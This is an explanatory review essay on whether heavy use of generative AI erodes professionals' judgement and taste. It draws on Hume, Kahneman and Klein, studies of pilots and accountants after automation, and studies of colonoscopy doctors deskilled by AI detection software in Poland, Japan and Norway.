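# Loss of expert judgement and taste under heavy use of generative AI

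## What expert judgement and taste are, and how they could decline

Generative AI systems produce text, code or images, unlike narrower software that flags or classifies things, such as a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan. Many professionals now use generative AI to draft work they once wrote themselves. Some researchers worry that skilled people who do this for years will become worse at telling good work from bad, and will start to approve work that is long, elaborate and formally complete but poor. Similar worries go back to the autopilot, and psychologists have studied its effects on pilots for decades. The evidence on experts who use generative AI is recent, limited and mixed.

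A senior engineer might have to approve a design document, which explains what software a team plans to build. A colleague drafted this one with AI. The tool is for an office of forty people, but the document runs to thirty pages, fills every section of the company's template, and includes a table of risks, four alternative designs and a plan for handling a million users. The engineer reads it through, finds nothing missing and approves it. Five years ago she would have cut the document by half and asked why the tool needed so many parts.

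The design is over-engineered, meaning it has more structure, options or safeguards than the task needs. The document may also be workslop, a recent word for AI-generated work that looks finished but does not advance the task. A reviewer can miss both faults by relying on checkable criteria, or requirements one can tick off, such as required headings, passing tests or the items in a marking rubric. The thirty pages meet all of those, so the engineer has to use judgement to reject them.

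### Judgement and taste

Judgement is the ability to decide well in cases that explicit rules do not settle. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes it as a sensitivity to what a situation calls for, which nobody could write down as a set of rules. Wood and Rebera also hold that machines lack judgement. That claim is more doubtful, but human judgement could decline whether or not it is true.

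Taste is the part of judgement that ranks work by quality, including qualities that no checklist covers. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) call much the same ability "discernment", and include in it the ability to tell what really fits a situation from what is "merely procedurally adequate". Taste also applies outside art. In *SuperSkillsStack*, a study of design students, Huang and Poon (2026) count an idea's practical and conceptual quality, as well as its looks, as matters of taste. The blogger Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) writes in *But where does taste come from?* that people with taste can often tell that something is bad without being able to explain why.

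This makes taste easy to dismiss. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume answered with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other good apart from a slight taste of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the group empties the barrel, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume argued that the two men would have been just as right if nobody had emptied the barrel, though they would have had a harder time proving it. An engineer who calls a document bloated is usually in that position, because nobody builds the smaller version.

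Experts also disagree with each other about quality, which makes it harder to show that one of them has got worse. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), evaluators scored AI-made designs on how well they followed the instructions, how usable they were and how good they looked. The researchers expected evaluators to agree most about instructions and least about looks. The results were less clear-cut, though the three scales did seem to capture different kinds of expert judgement. Evaluators also said taste was important once a design was technically competent. If so, reviewers will have to make more decisions based on taste as AI drafts improve, because fewer drafts will fail for obvious reasons.

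### How experts come to judge well

Hume described a good critic to explain how one person's verdict on a poem could be better than another's. Such a critic has good sense and fine perception, has practised, has compared many works, and is free from prejudice. Of these, heavy use of AI could plausibly change practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice.

Hume held that people learn to judge a kind of work in the same way that they learn to do it, through practice. An engineer who stops writing design documents gives up some of that practice. But Hume also counted frequent study of other people's work as practice, and an engineer with AI-assisted colleagues may read more documents than ever. His account therefore doesn't settle whether reviewing AI drafts dulls a person's taste, and much depends on how she reads them. He thought any important work needed more than one reading, because a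 "flutter or hurry of thought" goes with the first, and because some "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first but not later. A reviewer who approves every draft after a single skim doesn't read closely enough to notice when its appeal is superficial.

Hume's point about comparison gives a clearer prediction. He thought that people who have seen only a narrow range of work take the most polished thing they know for the best there is. If nearly everything the engineer reads comes from the same few AI systems, she may come to judge documents against the best recent AI draft. The remedy would then be to read some excellent documents from other sources.

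He used "prejudice" to mean judging a work as its author's friend or rival instead of looking at the work itself. An engineer who wrote the prompt for a draft may go easy on it, and one who resents AI may be unfair to it. Either could judge the draft differently without knowing where it came from.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein examined when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions are often good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their account, skilled intuition is a form of recognition that develops only when certain signs in the work reliably go with certain outcomes and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive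 care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not say how. Stock pickers do not meet both conditions, because public information offers almost no reliable signs of how a share will perform. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions appears only under identifiable conditions.

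AI could weaken both conditions. A long, careful document used to take its author days, so length and polish were some evidence that somebody had thought the problem through. They are much weaker evidence when AI can produce them in a minute. An engineer who still relies on them has not forgotten anything, but her intuition developed in situations she no longer meets, a point Rousse and Scapini make in more general terms.

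Feedback can also mislead in ways that are harder to notice. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes companies that test product ideas on simulated customers and screen them with AI-trained criteria, so their teams learn quickly from signals that may no longer match what real customers want. Kahneman and Klein retell an extreme case from the early twentieth century, in which a physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. Because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Similarly, an engineer who approves an AI-written draft could get worthless confirmation from an AI reviewer that favours the same features as the AI that wrote it.

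The problems with an over-engineered system emerge slowly, over years of maintenance, and often affect other people, so the engineer may never have had much feedback on this part of her work. If so, Kahneman and Klein's account implies that she had less skill to lose than her seniority suggests. They think professionals are normally expert in some of their tasks and not in others. Auditors, for example, can do well with accounts receivable and much less well with signs of fraud. A decline in one task is therefore weak evidence of a decline in the others.

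### Four explanations for one bad approval

The engineer may have lost the ability to see what is wrong with the document. Losing an ability through lack of practice is called deskilling. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue that AI is likely to cause it, because unused skills fade, and mental skills fade faster than mainly physical ones. They add that experts may not notice. A surgeon who operates with an AI assistant sees her operations go well and has no reason to wonder how she would do alone, whereas one who stops operating knows that she is out of practice. Their paper is theoretical, and when they wrote it they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

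She may instead still have the ability but no longer apply it fully, which is reduced effort. One common form is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which clinicians gave up a correct first judgement in about 5% of prescribing cases after wrong automated advice. Macnamara and colleagues distinguish this bias from deskilling because it ends when the tool is removed, whereas a lost skill returns only with practice. A thirty-page document is also harder to resist than a single recommendation. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, AI-written clinical notes typically fail by leaving things out or silently rearranging them, and a reader who is only half attending won't notice.

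With a shifted standard, the engineer can still tell better from worse, and would prefer a twelve-page version if someone put it next to the long one, but she now accepts work she would once have rejected. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reports a similar shift in 21 medical professionals, who sorted images of blood cells into normal cells and blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. When blast cells fell from 50% of the images to 20%, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal. Their ability to tell the two kinds apart did not fall. Without feedback, their threshold for calling a cell abnormal did not move significantly. The experiment took about forty minutes and did not involve AI, so it is evidence only that the threshold can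 move without a loss of ability.

It is also hard to predict which way a standard would move. Lyu and colleagues review other experiments in which people received no feedback and began to call more of the doubtful dots blue as blue dots became rarer among purple ones. A reviewer who behaved like that would become stricter as bad documents became rarer. Some changes of taste are also not faults. Hume thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, with no grounds for blaming any of these preferences. An engineer who has come to like fuller documents may have good reasons, perhaps after years of repairing undocumented systems.

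The remaining explanation is that the engineer hasn't changed but has too much to check. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that when AI lets people produce more, others may expect more from them, and faster. Suppose she used to have an hour to review a ten-page document and now has ten minutes for a thirty-page one. Her time per page has fallen from six minutes to twenty seconds. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource, and on that view even an excellent reviewer will approve bad work once she has more documents than she can review carefully.

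Poor output alone doesn't show which of these explanations applies, because in each case the reviewer signs the same thirty pages. Yet they call for different responses: practice for a lost skill, closer attention for reduced effort, better examples for a shifted standard, and less work for an overloaded reviewer. The explanations can also overlap, since someone who has had no time to read carefully for five years has also gone five years without practice.

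### Handing work over, losing a skill and never gaining one

People have always handed mental work to tools such as shopping lists and calculators, a practice psychologists call cognitive offloading, and much of the time they lose nothing they care about. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, earlier tools took over separate functions, while generative AI also explains, weighs alternatives and recommends what to do. This matters for expert judgement because weighing alternatives is an expert reviewer's job. According to the paper, the danger lies in unstructured delegation, where nobody has decided which parts of the work the person should keep.

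In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), some writers reported putting less effort into maintaining skills such as proofreading, correcting and summarising, and delegating these tasks to AI. Others reported putting more effort into work they thought AI could not fully replicate, such as emotional storytelling or developing a brand's voice. These reports describe effort and don't show whether the writers' skills improved or declined. But a writer who proofreads less and spends more time on a brand's voice may be losing one skill while improving another.

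The decline described so far affects people who already had the skill. A beginner who uses AI from the start may never acquire it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adopts Berzin and Topol's term for this, never-skilling, along with their term mis-skilling, which means absorbing the machine's errors and taking them for knowledge. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, mention a second-year hospital resident whose AI-generated note was flawless in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. The resident may never have learned to reason through such a case, and a reader could not tell this from the note. Among learners generally, Macnamara and colleagues expect those with a good AI assistant to do better than their peers until the assistant is taken away.

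Never-skilling could do more damage in the long run, since today's juniors would later review the work. A researcher interviewed in Scientific American (2026) warns that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well if they lack hands-on experience. But a study of students or trainees cannot show that experts lose skills they already have. The same person can also be an expert in some areas and a novice in others. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced clinician may be close to a beginner when she meets a condition for which she never built up a clear mental picture.

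Asking experts whether they have declined does not help much either. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports on three rounds of questions about how people solve problems. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%, and the paper interprets its results as an erosion of skill. But its figures mostly measure how often people used AI and how confident they felt. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right, so a fall in confidence could mean that people had lost skill, or that their skill was unchanged and they now saw it more accurately.

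Expert judgement also has to be measured without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that a person and an AI together are often more capable than before, while the person alone may be less capable. To show that expert judgement has declined, a study would have to follow the same experts over months or years and test their unaided performance, meaning how well they do or judge work when AI is not available. It would also have to give them enough time and reason to try, since otherwise a tired or hurried expert would look the same as one who had lost the skill.

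## Pilots and accountants after years of automation

Autopilots and accounting software took over skilled work long before generative AI existed. Researchers have tested airline pilots with their automation switched off and interviewed accountants whose firm withdrew their software. These studies are evidence of what can happen to experts who hand a task to a machine for years, but they don't establish that generative AI has the same effect.

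### Airline pilots without their computers

In an airliner, the autopilot and autothrottle move the controls, and the flight director works out which control movements the pilot needs to make. The flight management computer stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. Another system monitors the instruments and warns the crew when one fails. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) removed different combinations of these systems to see what pilots could still do.

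Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots volunteered for the experiment. They had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, flying a simulator beside a copilot who carried out orders but gave no advice.

All sixteen pilots had once trained thoroughly in flying by hand on the basic instruments, but only two said they still practised it even occasionally with the autopilot and flight director both off. They still did fairly well. When flying this way on the arrival, they went off course in one of 48 assignments and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in seven, compared with four under full automation, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments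 in one of the two hand-flown conditions. Casner and colleagues described these skills as rusty but largely intact.

The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the flight management computer, they had to steer by radio beacons, which meant following the flight closely and resetting the equipment at each point on the route. None of them still practised this. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, though nearly all could still tune the equipment and fly to a beacon. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot must give up a landing if the runway is not in sight, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one of the sixteen made no errors in the whole exercise.

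The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and introduced three instrument faults. With one exception, every pilot noticed every fault, but many did not follow up. When the altimeter began to lag, five pilots never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were working, and all five strayed from their altitude. In the last fault, every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen of the sixteen pilots worked out the problem, but fifteen also set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

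About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills only if they follow along while the computer navigates. The correlation, from a sample of sixteen, could also mean that inattentive pilots are worse at demanding mental tasks, whatever their history with automation.

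The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it can't show that any of them had got worse. Some may never have been good at diagnosing rare faults. Better evidence of loss comes from a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues took as their starting point. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had mostly survived, but their mental skills had declined significantly.

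Pilots' hand-flying skills can decline after years of automation. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and found that they fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a larger test, in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

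Mental skills may not all fade at the same rate. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with sixteen who had been away for six months to two years. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed more vulnerable than planning and prediction. The pilots in the second group had stopped flying altogether, so the study is about lack of practice in general, and both groups were small.

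### Why watching a machine is poor practice

Three decades before Casner's study, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why automation might weaken the people who supervise it. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she argued that designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the rest. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it goes wrong.

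Both tasks depend on knowledge that operators used to maintain by running the plant. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. An experienced operator who only watches for a long time may become inexperienced. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the work requires more skill than usual.

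Bainbridge did not think watching could replace this practice. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even full attention would not be enough, because the firm asks operators to check the decisions of a computer it installed for making better decisions than they do. Operators cannot redo the calculations in time, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

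She also reported a concern that automated plants were then relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most investment in training, since they give people the fewest chances to practise. Her suggestions included letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, which could also show them what they had forgotten.

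Bainbridge expected physical skills to fade along with mental ones, which fits the long-haul pilots better than the sixteen pilots in Casner's study. Casner and colleagues were more hopeful that attentive supervision might preserve a skill. If they are right, an engineer who reads AI drafts closely could keep her skills without writing any drafts herself. But they doubted that people could be taught to watch more attentively, because it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

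### Accountants whose software disappeared

When a company buys a machine, its accountants spread the cost over several years. In Finland, the amount they enter in the company's accounts can differ from the amount they report for tax, and the difference has to be tracked. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a firm of almost 1,000 people that had handed this work to specialised software. Its accountants entered the details of each asset, and the software calculated both sets of figures, filled in the tax forms and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

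The 2018 paper says the firm used the software for over a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account by the same group, gives the period as seven years, from 2008 to 2015. The firm then moved to a single general accounting system to simplify its computing, and the accountants had to manage these assets in spreadsheets.

Several times the accountants did not know how to calculate or report the yearly amounts. They also could not say beforehand which features the new system needed, because they did not know everything the old one had done. The old system had allocated the differences between the two sets of figures, and after the change nobody did this. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why balance sheets did not match. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report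 came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

The firm hired consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors and produce correct tax reports. Meanwhile the accountants studied the tax rules and the old software's manual, and used its stored customer records to work out how it had made its calculations. They solved example cases together and wrote manuals. Managers had only encouraged most of them to attend outside training, but now made it compulsory. By the middle of 2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

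The evidence is thin, though it comes from real work. The 2018 paper relies on three people who had used both systems, and the later paper on four directly affected people. All of them described their skills from memory, and nobody had tested them before or after. According to the 2018 paper, one of the three had never done this work by hand before the software arrived, so hers is a case of never-skilling. The missing allocations were also partly a management mistake. One accountant recalled that the new system's planners had dismissed the function as a luxury feature.

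### How the loss can feed on itself

The 2023 paper describes a cycle that starts with tedious work. The accountants could make the work easier by slowly getting better at it or by leaving it to the software, which helped at once. The software was so reliable that they stopped worrying about it and gradually gave up three habits that had kept them skilled. They rarely opened the function that explained its calculations. One accountant often stopped paying attention during training on tax rules, since the software would apply any changes. They also sent the software's reports to the tax agency without examining them, and one recalled pasting in its suggested answers when the agency had questions.

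Without these habits, the accountants forgot what they knew and did not learn the new rules. This made the work harder to do by hand, so they had more reason to rely on the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found a similar cycle among the managers. The software saved time and caused no visible problems, so the managers saw little need to enforce training. They made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. That accountant left soon after the firm dropped the software, when hardly anyone else knew how to do the work.

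Once the software was gone, the accountants pleaded for the same automation in the new system. The managers refused because they thought the accountants should have the skill themselves, so the accountants had to relearn it.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues built this model from interviews at one firm after the event. Professional accountants who reviewed it found it relevant to their work, but their review did not test whether each step causes the next. Lack of practice alone might explain much of the loss of expertise, without any change in attitude. The explanation function reassured the accountants that they could look up the reasoning whenever they needed it, but they hardly ever did.

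### How far the comparison with generative AI goes

Reviewing AI drafts involves mental tasks similar to the pilots'. An engineer reading a thirty-page design has to remember what the office needs while following a structure she did not create. If a claim looks doubtful, she has to check it against another source, much as the pilots needed to look at a second altimeter. The accountants' missing step may be an even closer parallel, because a reviewer has to know what should be in an AI draft to notice that something has been left out.

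*Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation*, a teaching case about accounting by Rinta-Kahila, Ruissalo and colleagues, places large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, on the same scale as simple rule-based software. The comparison is useful but limited, because autopilots and accounting software do not write arguments or designs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. It points out that people overseeing generative AI have to assess long texts or code that often have no single correct answer. Whether a pilot is within 300 feet of the assigned altitude does have a single correct answer, so Casner's results are direct evidence about tracking and diagnosis but only indirect evidence about judgement or taste. The accountants' work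 was somewhat closer to judgement, because the tax rules gave little practical guidance and people learned to interpret them through experience.

Generative AI might weaken skills more than earlier tools did, though *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats this as a hypothesis with only limited early support. The paper cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But those students were still being taught mathematics, while an expert who has AI write her drafts usually has no teacher to make sure she keeps practising.

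Generative AI still makes many mistakes, while the accountants' software made almost none, and this difference could help preserve skill. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in thinking about the plant. An engineer who corrects AI drafts every day may likewise keep more of her skill than someone watching a reliable autopilot. This protection would weaken as the drafts improved, and it would not extend to the faults she failed to notice. She also has more time than a pilot, because she can return to a document the next day if her workload allows it. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure.

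A more serious difference is that pilots and accountants were alerted to some of their mistakes. An alarm sounded when pilots strayed too far from their altitude, and the tax agency contacted the accountants when their figures did not match. The engineer gets no such warning when a design is over-engineered. She also uses her judgement every time she approves a draft, so a decline in it could do damage even while the AI is working normally.

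## Colonoscopy: doctors working without the AI they had grown used to

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a thin tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while checking the lining on a screen for small growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer, and removing them early prevents it. Polyps can be tiny, flat or hidden behind a fold, so even experienced doctors miss some.

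The usual measure of how well a doctor finds adenomas is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards or die from it. The measure is blunt, because a doctor who finds one of a patient's four adenomas scores the same as one who finds all four. It also depends heavily on the patients, since older people and men have more adenomas.

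Several companies now sell software that analyses the camera's live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, leaving the doctor to decide whether it is one. This is narrow detection software, not generative AI, and the skill at stake is mostly attention and recognition, so studies of colonoscopy are only indirect evidence about judgement and taste. Their advantage over the studies of pilots and accountants is that researchers can compare doctors' unaided results after the software arrived with the same doctors' results from before.

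### A fall at four Polish clinics

Four clinics in Poland began using AI detection software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived were left out, to allow time for doctors to get used to it.

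The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it arrived, in examinations done without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four of the doctors improved.

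In an interview in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the size and consistency of the fall surprised them, and that it "points to a genuine change in behavior". They had expected such experienced doctors to be less affected.

### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of other changes at the same time. One large change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over a period of similar length. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were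 busier and more tired, which would mean they had not lost any skill. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, which replaced some of the screening work, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did.

The extra patients may also have differed from the earlier ones. Across the study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so a modest change in the mix of patients could noticeably change the rate. The median age fell from 62 to 59. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into two groups at 60, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. Other changes, such as the higher proportion of men among the later patients, should have raised the rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that some differences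 between the earlier and later patients probably remain after the adjustment.

Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, also points out that the study does not include withdrawal times, which measure how long doctors took to draw the camera back out. Doctors who hurry this step see less of the colon's lining. Shorter times after the software arrived would have suggested that doctors were rushed or taking less care, while unchanged times would have made both explanations less likely.

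The study's other measures do little to support the claim. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the difference was not statistically significant. Advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and more likely to become cancer, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, says cancers and large polyps are much easier to see than small ones. Any loss was therefore probably in small adenomas, which take the most careful searching.

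When the doctors found adenomas in a patient, they found an average of 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If the doctors had become less watchful, they should sometimes have missed a second or third adenoma too, which would have lowered this average. The average could have stayed the same if fewer patients had any adenomas. This slightly favours a change in the patients as the explanation, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter.

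Chance is a bigger problem for claims about particular doctors than for the overall result. The doctors did on average about 42 unaided examinations each before the change and 34 after it. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist in Philadelphia, told The Hospitalist that his own rate could vary by 8% or more through luck in a sample that small. The detection rate fell most at the two clinics that had started highest, and Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. But chance could also produce this pattern, because a clinic that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It might also explain why the detection rate of the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the fourteen men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%.

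### The rate was also low with AI switched on

When the Polish doctors used the software, they found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3%. This was a little better than their unaided rate in the same months, but below their rate of 28.4% before any of them used AI. The odds ratio against that earlier rate was 0.80 (0.63 to 1.02), so the shortfall could be due to chance. Still, an earlier randomised trial of the same software had found a relative gain of about 20%, which would have raised these doctors' rate from 28.4% to about 34%.

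The adenoma detection rate seems to have dropped whether the software was on or off. If the doctors had only become worse at recognising polyps, the software should have made up for much of the loss, because it is designed to recognise them. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate in both cases even if the software helped as much as usual.

The doctors may instead have begun to search less carefully all the time. Bhuta notes that a doctor can miss a polyp in two ways, by failing to notice it on the screen or by never bringing it into view. The software can mark only what is on the screen, so it doesn't help with a polyp behind a fold that the doctor has not opened out. Less careful searching would therefore lower the detection rate even with the software running. The 25.3% figure counts against a simple loss of recognition, but it fits poorer searching and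 different patients equally well.

### No decline in Japan

A Japanese hospital installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed the hospital's doctors from January 2021 to December 2023. They paired each patient examined with AI with a similar patient examined without it, which left 4,712 patients. They also split the doctors into two groups at a detection rate of 25%, measured before the software was installed.

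The researchers tracked each doctor's results over time with a running total that shows whether they are drifting above or below the expected level. No doctor's performance without AI declined. The stronger doctors' learning curves became steeper in examinations without AI, which the researchers took as a sign of a sustained higher detection rate. The weaker doctors' curves without AI did not change significantly, although both groups did better with the software.

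Over three years, a slow loss of skill has time to appear, but doctors may also improve for other reasons. That improvement could hide some harm from the software, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The Polish researchers chose a short period partly to avoid this problem, but this meant that a single event, the suspension of screening, could distort their comparison.

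Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in Okumura's results had found more of the larger adenomas and more invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI. They suggested that the software might distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers pointed out that the numbers were small, with 31 invasive cancers found without AI and 16 with it, and that the cancers measured about two centimetres on average. They thought an unmeasured difference between the two groups of patients was a more likely explanation.

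That is a reasonable defence, since a doctor is unlikely to overlook a growth of that size because of a box elsewhere on the screen. But it means that careful matching did not make the two groups alike. This difference does not directly undermine the finding of no decline, which depends on changes within the unaided group over time. That finding would be in doubt if the mix of patients in that group had changed over the three years.

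### Norwegian doctors before, during and after AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 examinations by thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the two results do not come from rival research groups.

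The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The change from the first period to the last was not significant (odds ratio 0.93, 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six doctors did worse than at the start and three did better.

This result is only limited evidence against a decline, because its confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76. That would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so the two overlap, and both studies are compatible with a moderate decline of perhaps 15% to 20% in the odds.

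The Norwegian researchers also used a different measure. They counted only polyps of at least five millimetres, because the national register already records these and no laboratory result is needed. If the Polish doctors had mainly begun to miss very small adenomas, as their steady results for advanced adenomas suggest, the same change in Norway might not have shown up.

It is also unclear how much the experienced Norwegian doctors relied on the software, since their results did not improve when they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. If so, losing it would have had little effect on them.

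The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, and was 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the final rate was not significantly different from the first (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). These doctors gained experience throughout the study, and several did very few examinations in the final period, so the study can't show whether the software helped or hindered their learning.

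### Less effort, or no effect

Pedersen and colleagues think timing could explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors did theirs after the software was gone. A drop that lasts only as long as people use the software would appear in Poland but not in Norway.

A doctor who is used to having polyps pointed out might put less effort into searching even when the software is off, then search thoroughly again once it is gone for good. A lost skill, by contrast, would take practice to recover. The experienced Norwegian doctors' final examinations came, on average, only about four months after their examinations with AI, so any loss of skill must have been small or have disappeared quickly.

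The Polish doctors also still did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the later period, whereas the pilots who lost mental skills in the 1971 experiment had not flown at all for four months. Osmani wondered whether doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

An experiment with eye-tracking glasses shows how such a habit could begin. For *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 people, about half of them experienced. Everyone watched them all twice, three weeks apart, once with the software's boxes and once without. Their eyes travelled a median of 233 centimetres with the boxes and 249 without. In videos without a polyp, where people had to keep searching, the distance fell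 by about a tenth with the boxes, from 369 to 330 centimetres. The researchers suspected that viewers were waiting for a box to appear.

But the viewers found as many polyps with the software as without it, a median of 16 out of 17. They were no faster with it, although the software usually marked a polyp well before they did. They also mistook normal lining for a polyp more often with the software, in a median of six videos instead of four. The experiment therefore shows that people move their eyes less while the software is running. This could explain the Polish result only if it continued after the software was turned off, which the experiment doesn't show.

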